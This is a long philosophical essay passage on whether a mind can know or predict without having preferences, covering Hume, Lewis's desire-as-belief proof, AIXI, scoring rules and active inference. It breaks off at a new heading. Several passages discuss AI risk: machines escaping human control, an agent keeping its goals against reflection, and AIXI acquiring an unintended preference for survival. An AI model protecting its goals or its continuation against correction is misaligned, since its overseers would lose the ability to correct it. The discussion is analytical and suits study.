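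In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith used this difference to argue for Hume's view. He reasoned that being motivated means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Such a state is a desire, so motivation always includes a desire, whatever beliefs go with it. Smith explained "fit" by what beliefs and desires tend to do. If you open the fridge and see no milk, your belief that there is milk in it tends to disappear, while your desire for milk tends to persist and lead you to go to the shop.

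Some of Smith's opponents think that a single state, which philosophers call a "besire", can be both a belief and a desire. A woman's belief that she ought to visit her sick neighbour may motivate her to go, and it may also disappear if she learns that he has recovered. Smith replies that the belief and the motivation can always exist separately. If the same woman becomes depressed, she may remain sure that she ought to visit but have no desire to go.

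That answer makes it plausible that a mind can hold the judgment without the motivation, though it doesn't prove that she had two separate states when she was well.

### Caring without being able to act

On Smith's account, a desire is a state that disposes its owner to bring something about. Galen Strawson, another British philosopher, rejected this tie between desire and action in *Mental Reality* (1994) with a story about the Weather Watchers. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) includes a passage from it. The Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, fixed in one spot like trees, who are "profoundly interested in the local weather". They can think, feel and want things. One of them may long for the sun to come out and feel disappointed when it rains. But they have no limbs, voices or other means of acting, and Strawson adds that they are not even disposed to act.

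A defender of Smith's account might say that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) sets out Strawson's answer. A disposition is a readiness to do something under certain conditions, and those conditions cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of chemicals with the same composition as a human body would be disposed to applaud at the opera if somebody first arranged it into a person.

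Milligan thinks this limit rules out too little, because less outlandish conditions can make the claim just as empty. Someone who wishes a past event had gone differently might act if she believed she could change the past, but it does not follow that she is disposed to do anything now. He also points out that ordinary people have desires like the Weather Watchers'. A man may hope, purely for his friend's sake, that the friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet is correct, though nothing he does could make it so.

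Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that Strawson's story refutes the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, but finds little argument for his further claim that wanting is bound up with pleasure and displeasure. If Strawson were right about that too, a machine that felt nothing couldn't want anything, however relentlessly it pursued a target. It would still have goals in the behaviourist sense, and its pursuit of those goals could do harm.

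The Weather Watchers, like locked-in syndrome, show that a mind that does nothing may still have preferences, but not that a mind could forecast the weather without having any. We can describe without contradiction a Weather Watcher who forecasts as well as its neighbours and doesn't mind what happens. But Strawson made his creatures deeply interested in the weather, which would explain why they pay attention to it.

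Some patients with brain injuries come closer to a real example. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues, including Bruno Dubois, described people whose basal ganglia were damaged on both sides of the brain. These deep structures help to start and select actions. Several of the patients had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. Laplane and Dubois later named the condition auto-activation deficit. Left alone, the patients might sit or lie for hours doing nothing, without seeming bored, and some reported that their minds were empty. When asked a question or given a task, they could often respond normally, and several did well on intelligence tests. One man stood for three quarters of an hour with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move.

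These patients are weak evidence that an intellect can exist without preferences. There are few cases, the injuries vary, and some patients also had trouble with memory or planning. All of them had acquired their knowledge over years in which they had ordinary desires, and they may have kept some of their preferences. In *Disconnecting Force from Money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked thirteen such patients to squeeze a handgrip. The patients could squeeze harder or more softly when instructed to. When a harder squeeze would win them more money, they barely adjusted their effort to the amount at stake, although their skin still responded to it, as it does in an emotional reaction. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had cut the link between valuing a reward and working for it. On that reading, the patients are more like Weather Watchers who care what happens than like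 forecasters without preferences.

### Is wanting something the same as believing it good?

According to what Lewis called the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If that is right, an intelligence that foresaw everything and knew which outcomes were good could not be indifferent to them. Lewis tried to refute the thesis by showing that it conflicts with the standard rules for learning from evidence.

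Write V(A) for how much a person desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that

V(A) = P(A is good),

and that this holds both before and after she learns anything new. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, report that Lewis himself came to think his 1988 proof "needlessly complicated", and published a simpler one in 1996. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the version of the simpler proof in Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*.

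A villager hears that the council may build a road. She knows it would bring jobs and noise, but she can't decide whether it would be good overall and puts the probability at 50%. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that the council will build it, and she regards the two questions as unrelated. A well-informed friend then tells her only that the council will not build a good road. This means that the council will not build the road, or the road would not be good, or both.

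| | Probability before the message | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The message rules out the first row, and the other three are still equally likely. Her probability that the road would be good is now 1/3, so by the thesis her desire for it is also 1/3.

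Next she learns that the council will build the road. That leaves only the second row, in which the road is not good. Her probability that it is good drops to 0, so by the thesis her desire must drop to 0 too. But Lewis's proof also assumes invariance, the premise that merely learning something is true should not change how much one values it. Her desire must therefore stay at 1/3, which contradicts the drop to 0.

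Before the friend's message there was no conflict. If the villager had learned then that the council would build the road, only the first two rows would have remained, and her probability that it was good would have stayed at 50%. But the thesis and invariance together require the two questions to remain unrelated whatever she learns, and an ordinary piece of evidence can connect them. Lewis was unwilling to give up the rules for updating probabilities or the invariance premise, so he rejected the thesis.

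Lewis defended invariance, which may look like the weakest part of the argument. He imagined possibilities described in complete detail, including what is good in them. In one, pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer horribly for ever. Lewis said he would have to rate that possibility highly, because its description includes the claim that pain is good. He thought it almost certainly false, but its probability does not affect its rating. He argued that if learning a fact can't change the value of a completely described possibility, it should not change the value of A either.

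Bradley and List answer that the proof works only when facts and values are correlated, and that invariance isn't believable in those cases. For example, if the villager trusts her friend's message that no good road will be built, and a road is then built, she should think less of that road. But if she learns only plain facts, such as how the council voted, and her opinions about value are independent of those facts, her desire and her belief can always remain equal.

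Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, object to invariance for another reason. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of something measures how welcome the news of it would be. A healthy person who is nearly certain to survive the day won't be excited to hear that she will, but would be horrified to hear that she won't. As something desirable becomes more certain, its value as news shrinks towards zero, so invariance contradicts the theory Lewis assumed.

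Hájek and Pettit keep the premise and examine the word "good". If its meaning depends partly on the state of mind of the person using it, much as "here" depends on where the speaker is, then an update can change which belief has to match the desire. Lewis had considered this response and said that nobody should celebrate "such an easy victory", but Hájek and Pettit reply that it is still a victory.

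Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest among other things that the proof may apply only to extremely idealised reasoners. That might save the thesis for human beings, but not for an intelligence that foresees everything.

The replies to invariance seem to me right to reject it where evidence links facts and values.

Even so, the simple equation between desire and belief fails for a more ordinary reason, which is that a probability measures how sure you are that something is good, not how good it is. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You might be 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and 95% sure that saving both would be. The thesis then makes your desire to save both only about 5% stronger than your desire to save Ann alone, when most people would want it roughly twice as much.

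Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a repair that matches desire to expected goodness, the average of the possible amounts of goodness weighted by their probabilities. He argued that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept this version. It describes how a rational person's desires fit her opinions about value, but leaves open whether those opinions produce the desires and whether every intelligent mind must have such opinions.

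Lewis's proof also doesn't rule out the view that there is one objective good, the same for everybody, which all rational beings must desire. That view would most trouble anyone hoping for a mind without preferences. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, points out that Lewis did not try to refute it. Lewis disbelieved it, but he called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". Knowing the truth about value might equally lead to indifference. Bradley and Stefánsson note that if desires had to follow beliefs about goodness, and nothing was good, a rational being who knew this would desire nothing.

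### Reasons, and being moved by them

In *Desire as Belief*, Alex Gregory (2022) defends a newer version of the idea that avoids Lewis's equation. He holds that to want something is to believe that you have a reason to bring it about. According to a review in *Mind*, he applies this only to beliefs about one's own reasons. If I judge that my friend has good reason to phone her mother, that doesn't make me want to phone anybody. To want to act, I would have to think that I had a reason too, perhaps to remind her.

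On this account, a predictor could know what every person on earth has reason to do and still want nothing, as long as it had no beliefs about its own reasons. The reviewer doubts that all desires are beliefs, and describes a thirsty man who feels drawn to a pot of paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie, though he knows he has no reason to drink it. The man has a desire without the matching belief. Gregory allows for the opposite case, in which a soldier judges that he has most reason to charge but feels no motivation to do it. Gregory claims only that such beliefs dispose people to act.

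Other philosophers go further than Gregory in opposing Hume. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel granted that whenever people act on purpose, we can say they wanted to. But he argued that sometimes the desire is only a consequence of having seen a reason. Suppose a woman who isn't hungry buys food because she knows she will be hungry tomorrow. We may say that she wants to provide for tomorrow, but on Nagel's account she wants this because she recognises that tomorrow's hunger gives her a reason to act today. She doesn't need a prior desire to look after her future self. He thought other people's interests could move us in a similar way.

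A follower of Hume can answer that she does have such a desire, and that it is so common we don't notice it. We can't tell from the example alone which explanation is right, since both predict that she will go to the shop.

Christine Korsgaard argued in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that Hume's followers often assume what they need to prove. They point out that people can recognise a supposed reason and remain unmoved. But rage, grief or illness can also stop a person from taking the obvious means to something she wants, and nobody concludes that reasoning about means has no influence on action. A reason only has to be capable of moving someone insofar as she is rational. So whether reason could tell us what to aim at, as well as how to get it, depends on whether there are principles of reason about aims. Korsgaard thought Hume had not shown that there are none, and that observing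 people's failures could not show it either.

Derek Parfit held in *On What Matters* (2011) that facts about a thing give us reasons to want it or avoid it. In his view, the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid future agony, even someone who does not care about it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He is not mistaken about what will happen or how it will feel, but Parfit thought his preference irrational.

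If Parfit is right, a mind that foresaw everything would have reasons to prefer some futures, whether or not it did prefer them. A system that predicted an epidemic and was indifferent to it would be missing something important, which is that the epidemic would be bad. But Parfit distinguished between whether a reason is good and whether it can motivate anyone. The nature of an epidemic gives reasons to prevent it, but whether those reasons will motivate a particular system depends on how the system works.

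Nagel and Korsgaard connect the two claims for beings who are rational in a demanding sense that includes responding to reasons for action. An intelligence could have Laplace's powers of calculation without being rational in that sense. It could predict perfectly which people would call agony bad, what arguments they would give, and what they would do about it. One might object that it would still not know everything, because it would fail to grasp that agony is bad. Whether it would be missing a moral fact is a question about ethics that forecasts cannot settle, since a system without that insight could make all the same predictions.

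### Any intelligence with any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi.

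The words "more or less" allow for several exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. It may also lack the processing power to connect a goal to its decisions, which may be necessary for it to have the goal at all. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easily engineers could give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they chose.

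Bostrom noted that Hume's theory supports the thesis, because it rules out the suggestion that enough intelligence would produce certain beliefs, which would then produce certain motives. But the thesis does not require Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs do motivate people, an intelligent machine might never acquire them, or might have stronger desires that override them. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man could have as much of that skill as anyone and use it to plan his painful Tuesdays.

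Bostrom's thesis that an intelligent agent could have any goal leaves open whether it needs one, though writers sometimes cite the thesis as if it showed that an intelligent system could have no goals at all. Every point on his graph represents an agent with some goal, and his definition of intelligence includes planning, which always serves some end, even if somebody else supplies it. We would need a separate argument to show that a system could be superb at prediction, never plan anything, and have no goals. Hume's view comes closer to providing one, because if reasoning never creates a first desire, better reasoning won't either.

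In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticised how others have used Bostrom's thesis in a well-known argument for the danger of AI. The argument combines the thesis with the claim that machines will become intelligent enough to escape human control. Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in these two premises. In the orthogonality thesis, it means skill at reaching a given goal. But to outwit humanity, a machine would seem to need the general intelligence that people have, and people can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. A machine clever enough to be dangerous might therefore be able to question a goal such as counting sand, and might give it up.

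The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the original argument in a reply published the same year. He argued that being able to think about a goal does not mean that one will give it up. A machine that counts sand could read all of moral philosophy, understand why people find its goal pointless, and still keep the goal because changing it would usually not lead to more counted sand. Bostrom had given the same reason for expecting agents to protect their final goals. The reply works as long as the machine judges its goals by the ones it already has. Müller and Cannon could insist that real reflection uses some other standard, but they would then need to explain why that standard would motivate the machine, which is again the disagreement between Hume and Nagel.

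A system with no final goals could not reflect in this way, because it would have no standard for judging a proposed goal. It could still describe the arguments for caring about agony and predict how many people each would persuade. If Hume is right, no amount of description or prediction would give it a preference. If Nagel is right, it might acquire one by coming to see a reason as its own, which takes more than predicting what others will count as a reason.

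## Where does preference enter the mathematics of prediction and choice?

Anyone who writes down a formula for an ideal predictor or an ideal agent has to include each ingredient explicitly, so a reader can delete one term and work out what is left. This comes close to removing the desires from a human mind to see whether the knowledge still works without them, which nobody can do.

### Why the true probability gets the best score

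The penalty that developers use to train language models, −log p, is also a standard way to grade weather forecasts. Suppose that it rains on 30% of days like today, and that a forecaster reports a probability p. Rain costs her −ln p and a dry day costs her −ln(1 − p), so her expected penalty is

L(p) = −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p).

L is 0.76 for a report of 10%, 0.61 for a report of 30%, and 0.69 for a report of 50%. It is lowest at 30% because its slope, −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), is negative below 30% and positive above it.

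The same holds for any number of outcomes. Write q(y) for the true probability of outcome y and p(y) for the reported one. A forecaster who reports p when the truth is q pays, on average, an extra

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)], summed over the outcomes y.

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1, and therefore

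−D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(p/q) ≤ Σ q(p/q − 1) = Σ p − Σ q = 1 − 1 = 0.

The two sides are equal only when p matches q for every outcome, so the true distribution is the one best report. A method of grading forecasts that has this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), the expected penalty would be 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, and the forecaster would minimize it by forecasting no chance of rain. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the search for better rules to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, who wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

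If the forecaster is also a farmer to whom rain is worth 100, her expected loss becomes L(p) − 0.3 × 100, or L(p) − 30. Subtracting 30 from the expected loss of every possible report doesn't change which report has the lowest, so she should still report 30%. So should a neighbour who dreads rain. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that adding an amount to the loss doesn't change the best report if that amount depends only on the outcome. The farmer's preference would affect her best report if somebody paid her for a particular forecast, or if her forecast could change the chance of rain.

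### An ideal predictor and an ideal agent

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every explanation a computer could run. It sees a string of symbols x and gives it the weight

M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(h)</sup>, summed over the programs h for which the output U(h) begins with x.

Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and ℓ(h) is the length of program h in bits. The factor 2<sup>−ℓ(h)</sup> is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so short programs count for much more than long ones. The probability that symbol b follows x is M(xb)/M(x).

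Suppose the string so far is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 for ever. The other is 15 bits long, prints these ten symbols and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits and the longer one has all the weight.

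*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient predictor on average over all computable environments. Solomonoff proved that if a computable random process generates an infinite string of 0s and 1s, the expected squared errors of the forecasts add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of that process. The choice of U gives some explanations more initial weight, but this affects predictions less and less as evidence comes in. No real computer can calculate the sum, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever halt, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains.

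The formula for M contains program lengths and a test of whether each program fits the data. It has no term for how good or bad an outcome would be. (Some of the programs may simulate worlds with inhabitants who have goals, and some researchers argue that these could corrupt the predictions.)

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, turned this predictor into an agent, which he called AIXI, in 2000. At step k AIXI takes the action

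a<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(h)</sup>,

where the last sum covers the programs h for which U(h, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) = o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>…o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program h is now a possible environment, which takes in the agent's actions a and puts out observations o, each with a numerical reward r. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the last sum as Solomonoff's weighting with actions included. It measures how plausible a whole future is, given what AIXI does in it. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future, from the present step k to the final step m. The remaining sums average over what the environment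 might do, and each "max" stands for AIXI choosing its best action at that step. "Arg max" selects the action with the highest result.

An example with one step left shows what the bracket contributes. AIXI can pull lever A, which gives an 80% chance that a bell rings, or lever B, which gives a 30% chance.

| Reward | Value of lever A | Value of lever B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the bell rings | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
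| 1 if the bell stays silent | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |
| 0 in either case | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The forecasts are the same in all three rows. When the rewards are zero, every action has an expected value of zero, so AIXI has no reason to prefer either lever. It also has no reason to pull a lever just to find out what happens, since it explores only when the knowledge might bring more reward later. It can still predict what would follow from pulling either one. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) first defines the probability of what the agent will see given its actions, and then introduces reward.

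The predictor can even forecast rewards, because AIXI receives them as part of its input. With the bracket deleted, the predictor could still predict that lever A would earn more points.

Replacing the rewards with a constant, unlike deleting them, can create a preference. Every action would again tie if the probabilities of all futures added up to 1, but in Solomonoff's weighting they can add up to less, because some programs stop producing output. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it will die. AIXI would favour actions that keep the data coming if the constant reward were positive, and actions that stop the data if it were negative. A programmer who gave every outcome the same positive score could therefore create a preference for survival without meaning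 to.

### Priorities hidden in a loss function

A predictor with unlimited data and computing power would get the best possible score under every strictly proper scoring rule. Real predictors make mistakes, and somebody has to decide which mistakes matter most. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, even after infinitely many forecasts.

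Suppose the chance of a flood is 50% in wet weeks and 1% in dry weeks. Anna is right about wet weeks but puts the chance in dry weeks at 0.01%. Ben is right about dry weeks but says 60% in wet ones. The table shows how much more each loses than a perfect forecaster in the weeks they get wrong. Brier's rule penalises the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

| | Mistake | Extra logarithmic penalty | Extra squared penalty |
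|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Says 0.01% instead of 1% | 0.036 | 0.0001 |
| Ben | Says 60% instead of 50% | 0.020 | 0.01 |

If wet and dry weeks are equally common, Ben wins under the logarithmic rule and Anna wins easily under Brier's. Both rules reward honest forecasts, and neither ranks floods above dry land. But whoever chooses the logarithmic rule has decided that almost ruling out a rare disaster is a worse mistake than being 10 points off about a common one.

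The logarithmic rule also gives no credit for near misses. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) notes that it is the only proper rule whose score depends solely on the probability given to what happened. If the temperature is 20 degrees, a forecaster who put most of her probability on 21 scores no better than one who put it on 35, provided both gave 20 the same small chance. A farmer worried about frost might want a rule that scores these two forecasters differently.

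When a model has limited capacity, its designers face similar choices about whose predictions should be more accurate. Imagine a small model that can't tell apart two groups of patients, whose true risks of a complication are 10% and 30%, and must give them all the same probability. If the groups are the same size and count equally, the logarithmic penalty is lowest at 20%. If the designers count each patient in the second group three times, it is lowest at 25%, which is more accurate for the second group and less accurate for the first. A larger model that could tell the groups apart would report 10% and 30% under either weighting, so this kind of priority affects the output only while the model can't make the relevant distinctions.

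Counting one answer double, as in the classifier that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, has a more lasting effect. Suppose that the classifier examines scans, and that training doubles the penalty whenever a tumour is present. For a scan with a 30% chance of showing a tumour, the expected penalty is

−2 × 0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Doubling the penalty has doubled the odds, from 3:7 to 6:7. Extra capacity doesn't help here, since 46% is exactly the report that minimises this loss. A doctor who knew about the weight could halve the odds and recover the 30%. One who took 46% for an ordinary probability would be acting on somebody else's judgment that a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and might then apply her own judgment on top of it.

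Fornasiere and colleagues count the unweighted classifier as free of preference because its objective follows naturally from making observations. But if a hospital's archive contains every tumour scan twice, training the unweighted classifier on it produces the same 46% as the doubled penalty. Their definition therefore needs a condition on the data as well as on the formula.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add such a condition in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's more technical account of its design. They require the training data and the predictor's starting assumptions to be "purely epistemic inputs", meaning that nobody has chosen them to push the answers in a particular direction. They also acknowledge that honesty involves a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and they are especially concerned about confident falsehoods. That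 priority is sensible for a system meant to warn people of danger, but it still involves a judgment about which errors are worse. It is separate from consequence-invariance, their requirement that training should not reward a predictor for what its predictions bring about.

### What competence reveals about a world model

AIXI would still have its model of the world if its reward were deleted. The converse question is whether an agent could pursue goals well without a model. In the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour did not need explicit representations, because a robot could use the world as its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions a competent agent must have a world model.

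Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can see in full. Every state is reachable from every other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities of each action's results never change. The agent receives a goal from outside, such as "reach this state, then that one", and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. For every goal of up to n successive steps, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

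Their proof extracts these estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a robot's push is to open a stiff door. She gives the robot a goal it can reach in two ways. It can raise its left arm and succeed if the door opens on at most k of its next 20 pushes, or raise its right arm and succeed if the door opens more often than that. If each push has a 35% chance of opening the door, the chance of at most 6 openings is 42% and the chance of at most 7 is 60%. A robot that always takes the route more likely to succeed will therefore raise its right arm when k is 6 and its left arm when k is 7. By varying k and seeing where the robot switches arms, the experimenter can learn from its choices alone that roughly one push in three succeeds.

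For a true transition probability P, Richens and colleagues show that the error of the resulting estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P at 35% and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points when n is 101, and within about 2 when n is 1,001. If an agent can sometimes achieve very long goals, it must have an accurate model even if it fails often. Rare events are a partial exception, because the error can be large compared with a small P, and an imperfect agent may never have learned about them.

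The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals one step ahead without its choices revealing anything about the size of the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is better, not how much better it is.

They also tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of random experience and extracted a model from each. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, so the method may work in cases the proof doesn't cover. But the environment was tiny, so the result doesn't show that anyone could extract a usable model from an agent that works in the real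 world.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the conditions. The agent may choose at random and need not see the full state of its environment, provided its failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes separately shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with just two alternative routes are enough, which makes the generality requirement easier to meet.

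Cifuentes points out that, in the extension to hidden states, an agent that sees nothing useful can achieve the test goals by moving at random after its first choice, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach every state. It may never find out that it has succeeded. Its first choice still depends on the true probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states of the world. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

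Both theorems show that a system competent at many goals must have a world model, but neither shows that a system with a world model must have goals. Richens and colleagues relate their result to two other calculations involving a model, a goal and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy. Researchers who infer a person's goals from behaviour use a model and a policy to find a goal. The new theorem uses a policy and known goals to find a model. Each calculation needs two of the three to find the third, so a model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy.

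The theorem gives less reason to hope that models and agents can be kept far apart. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to work out good actions for any well-defined objective without further contact with the environment. A predictor with such a model needs only a goal and a planning program to become a capable agent, and a user can supply both.

### Preferences written as expectations

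The doubled classifier stores a priority inside a number that looks like a probability. Predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, combines preference and prediction in a similar way by design. In these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Acting in this way is part of what the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues call active inference. A person who expects her skin to be warm but feels cold can reduce the error by putting on a coat. In the simplest version of the theory, she doesn't need a separate desire for warmth.

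Critics asked why such a creature wouldn't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since its predictions of darkness and silence would always be right. Junker and colleagues report that the philosopher Colin Klein (2018) and the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone (2020) used this dark-room problem to argue that the theory leaves something out. People do leave dark rooms, and the ordinary explanation is that they want things outside. Klein also argued that predictions alone don't move anyone to act, and that a creature needs some measure of value to choose between possible actions.

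Defenders replied that evolution gives a living creature "optimistic" expectations of being fed, warm and supplied with new information, and that it keeps these expectations whatever its senses report. In a dark room it soon gets hungry, which it did not expect, so staying there produces prediction error. The philosopher Andy Clark (2020) described desires as predictions on different timescales. On his account, a thirsty person predicts that she is already drinking, and she removes the resulting error by getting a glass of water.

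Klein (2020) raised a problem for this reply. An expectation such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must persist despite contrary evidence to produce action. Otherwise, a person who had gone thirsty for two days could conclude that she is someone who stays thirsty, which would remove the error without a drink. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, the expectation should change at once. The theorist could add exceptions for contaminated water, salt water and water that belongs to someone else, but the list would never end. A follower of Hume can explain the change more simply by saying that her beliefs about water stay largely the same and she now wants a different drink. Klein drew here on David Lewis, who wrote that "any values can go with any credences".

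Since 2015 Friston and his colleagues have also used a different formula, in which an agent compares possible policies by their expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))].

The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest G. E is an average over the observations o that the agent expects to make under that policy, and s is the hidden state of the world. Q stands for the agent's beliefs, before and after an observation. P(o | C) is the "prior preference", a probability distribution that gives high values to the observations the agent favours. The first term is therefore low when the agent expects to observe what it favours. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the agent expects its beliefs to change, and so how much it expects to learn.

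Suppose an agent is in a dark room where there is certainly no food, and it thinks there is a 50% chance of food in the kitchen. It can stay where it is or go to the kitchen and find out. The table shows G for three agents with the same beliefs but different prior preferences.

| Prior preference for finding food | G if it stays | G if it looks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.51 | Looks |
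| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | Looks |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.51 | Stays |

The agent in the top row leaves the room because it prefers food, and the agent in the bottom row stays because it prefers going without food. So the formula allows for an agent that likes dark rooms, and whether a particular agent does depends on the values someone assigned to P(o | C).

The agent in the middle row favours neither outcome, yet it still goes to look. When the prior preference is the same for every observation, only the second term distinguishes between policies, so the agent picks the one from which it expects to learn most. AIXI without rewards is indifferent between its levers, but an active-inference agent without preferences about food still has a reason to act on the world, because curiosity is built into its formula. Building a predictor with no preferences at all would mean removing both terms.

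In *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues accept that the theory keeps beliefs and desires separate. The agent can believe it is in one state while favouring an observation it has not yet made. They add that maximising expected utility is a special case of the formula, with ln P(o | C) serving as the utility function. In the top row, food is nine times as "probable" as no food, so its utility is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

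Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing has split into two theories. One uses optimistic expectations and needs no desires, but it has trouble explaining how people choose between actions and how their values change. The other uses expected free energy and explains more by bringing back something that functions as a desire.

Treating prediction and preference as one thing has some merit. A healthy person's expectation of a body temperature near 37 degrees is an accurate forecast, partly because she puts on a coat when she gets cold. Like the 20 in the heating controller, the number alone doesn't show whether it is a forecast or a target. The difference appears after a disappointing outcome, when a person revises a forecast but keeps a desire, as with the missing milk in the fridge. P(o | C) behaves like a desire, since the agent does not lower it when food fails to arrive.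 Active inference, at least in the version with expected free energy, therefore still contains preferences, expressed as a probability distribution.

In the kitchen example, where looking settles the question, G is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent expects to observe and what it favours. The weather forecaster's extra penalty is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence. She can reduce it only by moving her report towards the truth, because she can't change the weather, whereas the agent holds what it favours, P(o | C), fixed and reduces the divergence by changing what happens.

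## Can a prediction stay neutral when people act on it?

A weather forecaster can report her true probability of rain without affecting the weather. But a forecast that a bank will fail can make failure more likely, because customers who read it may withdraw their money. The proof that an honest report gets the best expected score assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. When people act on a forecast, that assumption fails, and a system built only to be accurate can end up favouring some outcomes over others.

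*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Other performative predictions prevent the outcome they predict, as when a driver hears a collision warning and brakes in time.

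Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p, and the true probability of the event after people react is f(p). In Pearl's notation, f(p) is P(event | do(publish p)). LawZero's design likewise treats publishing a prediction as an intervention. A prediction is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f.

### Can a predictor foresee its own effects?

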